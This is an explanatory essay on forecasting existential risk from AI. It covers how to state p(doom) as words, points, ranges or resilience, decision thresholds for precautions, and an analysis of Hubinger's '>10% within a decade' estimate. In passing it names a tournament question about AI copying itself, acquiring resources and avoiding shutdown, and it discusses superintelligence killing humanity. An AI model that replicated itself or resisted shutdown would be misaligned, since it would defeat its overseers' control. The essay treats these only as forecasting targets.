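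One alternative is to use words. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was in charge of the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Narayanan and Kapoor have the same problem when they recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI is "negligible", since a reader can't tell whether that means 1% or one in a million.

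Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower. So people can disagree about how worrying the same percentage is. But the number was still useful, because without it nobody would have known how differently Khan used the word "optimist".

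Another reply is that decisions already depend on probabilities. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is large enough to matter, but participants rarely say how large they think it is. A government that decides against a precaution because the danger is too remote has also made a forecast, even if nobody wrote it down. Not every decision implies a forecast, though, since someone who opposes a law because they think it wouldn't work could put the risk at 1% or 50%.

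Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could know this if forecasts of that risk are as unreliable as they argue. He also thought that policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable way to decide who has to give reasons, but it doesn't lower the risk.

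Karger defends stated numbers mainly because they let people trace a disagreement to its source. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave only about a 1% chance that independent testers would find, by 2030, that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If testers did find this, the sceptics' estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%. So they would find such a discovery alarming, but they don't expect it. Without numbers, they might have said only that they weren't worried about AI copying itself, which could equally mean that they thought it possible but harmless.

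Karger compares this work to surveys of economists' inflation forecasts, which go back to the 1960s and show how expectations change. But economists learn within a year or two whether they were right. He admits nobody knows how to get accurate answers about very unlikely events, so the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. He also says policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers, and prefer an analyst who can explain what drives the risk.

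Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want forecasters to publish their evidence and explain how they reached their figures, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. Both sides therefore agree that a percentage without reasons is of little use to a government. They disagree about whether a carefully explained guess should count for anything when nobody can check it.

### Should a credence be a point or a range?

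Some philosophers think that using a single number is itself a problem. James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argues that such a number is often more precise than the evidence supports. Suppose a coin comes from a factory that makes coins with every possible bias, and nobody knows anything else about it. Someone might treat every bias as equally likely and say that heads has a 50% chance. She would then have to say that the chance of fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses is exactly 17 in 101, slightly more than the chance of rolling a six with a fair die. Joyce doubts that knowing so little about a coin could justify such an exact answer.

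He would represent her belief as a set of probability functions, each of which gives a precise probability to every claim. Mahtani lists versions of this idea going back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. People often summarise such a set as a range, for example 5–40% for AI takeover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* points out that ranges leave out how the probabilities of different claims are related. Someone could give a range of 10–90% both to "governments will act in time" and to "governments won't act in time". The ranges don't show that the two probabilities add up to 100% in every function in her set.

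New evidence updates every function in the set separately. If a person with a range of 5–40% learned something four times as probable in a world heading for takeover as in one that isn't, her range would become 17–73%. If she had instead expressed complete ignorance by including every probability between 0 and 100%, the same evidence would multiply all the odds by four and raise each probability, but the set would still cover the same range. She could keep learning about AI without ever narrowing it.

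Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational person always has precise credences. In his argument, someone offers this person two bets on the same claim, one right after the other. She knows that both are coming and cares only about how much money she makes.

| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
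| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both is a mistake. A person with a precise credence would refuse Bet A only if her credence were above 60%, and Bet B only if it were below 40%, so she would never refuse both. But suppose her credence is 10–80%. Bet A's expected value then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and Bet B's from −$7.50 to $10. If she may refuse a bet whenever some probability in her range makes its expected value negative, she may refuse both and miss out on the guaranteed $5.

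She could avoid this by planning her two answers together. Elga objects that her decision about Bet B would then depend on what she did about Bet A, even though accepting Bet B changes her winnings by the same amount either way. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele reply that his assumptions about rationality are too strong, and that a person with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

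Ranges are also hard to score. Under a *strictly proper* scoring rule, a person expects to do best only by reporting what she really believes. The Brier score is strictly proper for single probabilities. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use a theorem that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities. This is a problem for Joyce, who also thinks that credences are rational because of how close they are to the truth. It would also be a problem for a forecasting tournament that accepted ranges, since some forecasters could expect to score at least as well by reporting a range they didn't believe.

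A range is a more honest answer than a single number for someone who can't choose between 5% and 40%. But it doesn't show whether she leans towards one end, or how much a few hours of reading might change her mind.

### How easily would the number move?

A precise credence can come with a statement of its *resilience*, which is how little the person expects it to move when new evidence or arguments arrive. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a measure in the 1970s:

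resilience = 1 − the largest value of |P(claim) − P(claim if e)|

Here *e* stands for each piece of evidence the person might get. The vertical bars mean that a rise and a fall in credence of the same size count equally.

Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that a coin she knows to be fair will land heads. Learning who will toss it or how it landed last time wouldn't change her credence, so its resilience is 1. She also gives a 50% chance that it is now before noon in a town she has never heard of. A few seconds online would move that credence to almost 0 or 100%, so its resilience is about 0.5, the lowest possible for a credence of 50%. Resilience depends on what evidence the measure includes. If it included seeing the coin land, her credence in heads would be no more resilient than her guess about the town.

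If someone offered her $100 for a correct answer to either question and she had to reply at once, each offer would be worth $50. If she had a minute to look things up, the coin offer would still be worth $50, but the town offer would be worth almost $100. When a credence isn't resilient, it is worth gathering more information and avoiding decisions that are hard to reverse.

The example of the town comes from *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2020), which suggests stating resilience alongside the number. A forecaster could say that there is a 12% chance of a famine in South Sudan this year, but that she would expect her estimate to move by six percentage points if she spent another five hours on the question. Or she could say 12% and add that she is 95% sure a group of superforecasters would give a median between 0 and 45%. Lewis prefers either statement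 to rounding the figure to 10% or saying "pretty unlikely", because rounding loses information without showing how unsure she is.

For AI risk, someone might say "20%, but after a month of study I'd probably be at 10% or 30%". This would also partly answer Gold, since few people would mistake it for a measurement.

High resilience doesn't show that a credence is well founded, because someone who refuses to listen to any argument also has a very resilient p(doom). Resilience is also different from how much a person's answers swing from day to day without new evidence, so someone whose answers vary a lot should mention that too.

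### When does the exact figure matter?

In a comment on a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus, a PhD researcher who works on modelling AI risk recommends starting with the decision. People care about p(doom) mainly because a higher risk would justify a larger sacrifice to reduce it. A simple comparison of costs and expected losses gives the lowest probability at which a precaution is worthwhile:

threshold = C / (r × L)

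C is the cost of the precaution, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and r is the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes. Suppose the loss is 1,000 units. Requiring companies to report AI accidents costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk, so its threshold is 1/(0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. Delaying the most powerful systems for two years costs 50 units and removes half the risk, so its threshold is 10%. With these invented figures, the expected benefit of each policy after subtracting its cost is:

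| Probability of catastrophe | Accident reporting | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | −0.6 | −48 |
| 5% | +4 | −25 |
| 20% | +19 | +50 |

Two people who put the risk at 5% and 20% should both support accident reporting, because both estimates are above its 1% threshold. Their disagreement does matter for the delay, because the 10% threshold lies between their estimates. Someone at 0.4% should oppose both policies. Someone with a range of 5–40% can still decide to support reporting, but that range doesn't settle whether to support the delay.

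A figure above the threshold can still matter for other decisions. Sempere writes that the difference between his 10% and other people's much higher estimates doesn't matter much in practice, though it does make him somewhat more worried about dangers other than AI, and keener on precautions such as bunkers that would help against several of them. Someone who agrees that reducing AI risk deserves money may also need a better estimate to decide how much.

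Sometimes a decision depends more on how much an action would reduce the risk than on the total risk. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) explains why the mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, despite not knowing how worried he should be. He reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The result is the same whether the risk falls from 30% to 29.9% or from 1% to 0.9%. The calculation assumes that the risk is at least 0.1% to begin with and that mathematicians can reduce it by that much. The second assumption is as much of a guess as any p(doom).

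The threshold also depends on how large a loss, L, a person has in mind. If L is the eight billion people alive today, accident reporting might have a threshold of 1%. If L includes 10¹⁶ people who might live in the future, the threshold falls to about one in 125 million. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is a reason to believe in God. If L is large enough, nearly any precaution is worthwhile at nearly any probability. The dispute is then about how to value future lives, and a better estimate of the risk wouldn't resolve it.

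### Seven questions to ask about a stated probability

A reader can ask what outcome a p(doom) covers, by what date, and what the forecaster assumes about efforts to prevent that outcome. She can then ask which premises produced the number, whether it is an inside view, what question or conversation prompted it, and how much the forecaster expects it to change. The table applies these questions to Hubinger's ">10% within the next decade", using his reported statements.

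| Question | On record? | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcome? | Yes | AI kills all humans |
| By when? | Yes | Within ten years, so by about September 2036 |
| With what effort at prevention? | Partly | Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence; nothing about laws or treaties |
| From which premises? | Partly | AI may soon build smarter versions of itself; no probabilities for the steps |
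| Inside view or adjusted? | Unclear | It is what he "personally" thinks |
| In answer to what? | Yes | He was supporting Coxon's resignation post, and chose his own words |
| How likely to move? | No | |

Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stresses that the figure is Hubinger's own and that Anthropic hasn't adopted it. The radio station Gaydio reports that he also called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from self-improving AI. But he didn't explain how such systems would kill everyone, according to the news site MyJoyOnline.

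His answers do limit what he can believe. If nearly all of the risk comes from superintelligence, his figure is roughly the probability that it arrives by 2036 multiplied by the probability that, if it does, it kills everyone by then. For the product to exceed 10%, both must be above 10%. If he thinks superintelligence is 90% likely to arrive by then, he must put the second probability above 11%, and if he thinks its arrival is only 20% likely, he must put it above 50%. Anyone trying to change his mind would need to know which of these is closer to his view. The ">" sign also sets no upper limit, so his credence could be 11% or 60%.

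The more weight a reader gives Hubinger's number, the more it should change her own estimate. If hers is 0.5% and she gives his 10% a tenth of the weight in an average, she arrives at 1.45%, which is enough to support accident reporting in the example above but far too low to support the delay. She would cross the 1% threshold by giving his number only slightly more than a twentieth of the weight. She would give far less to someone who announced, without evidence, that aliens were about to land. Whether Hubinger deserves more depends mostly on his reasons for expecting superintelligence soon and for thinking it would kill everyone, which he only begins to give in his statement.
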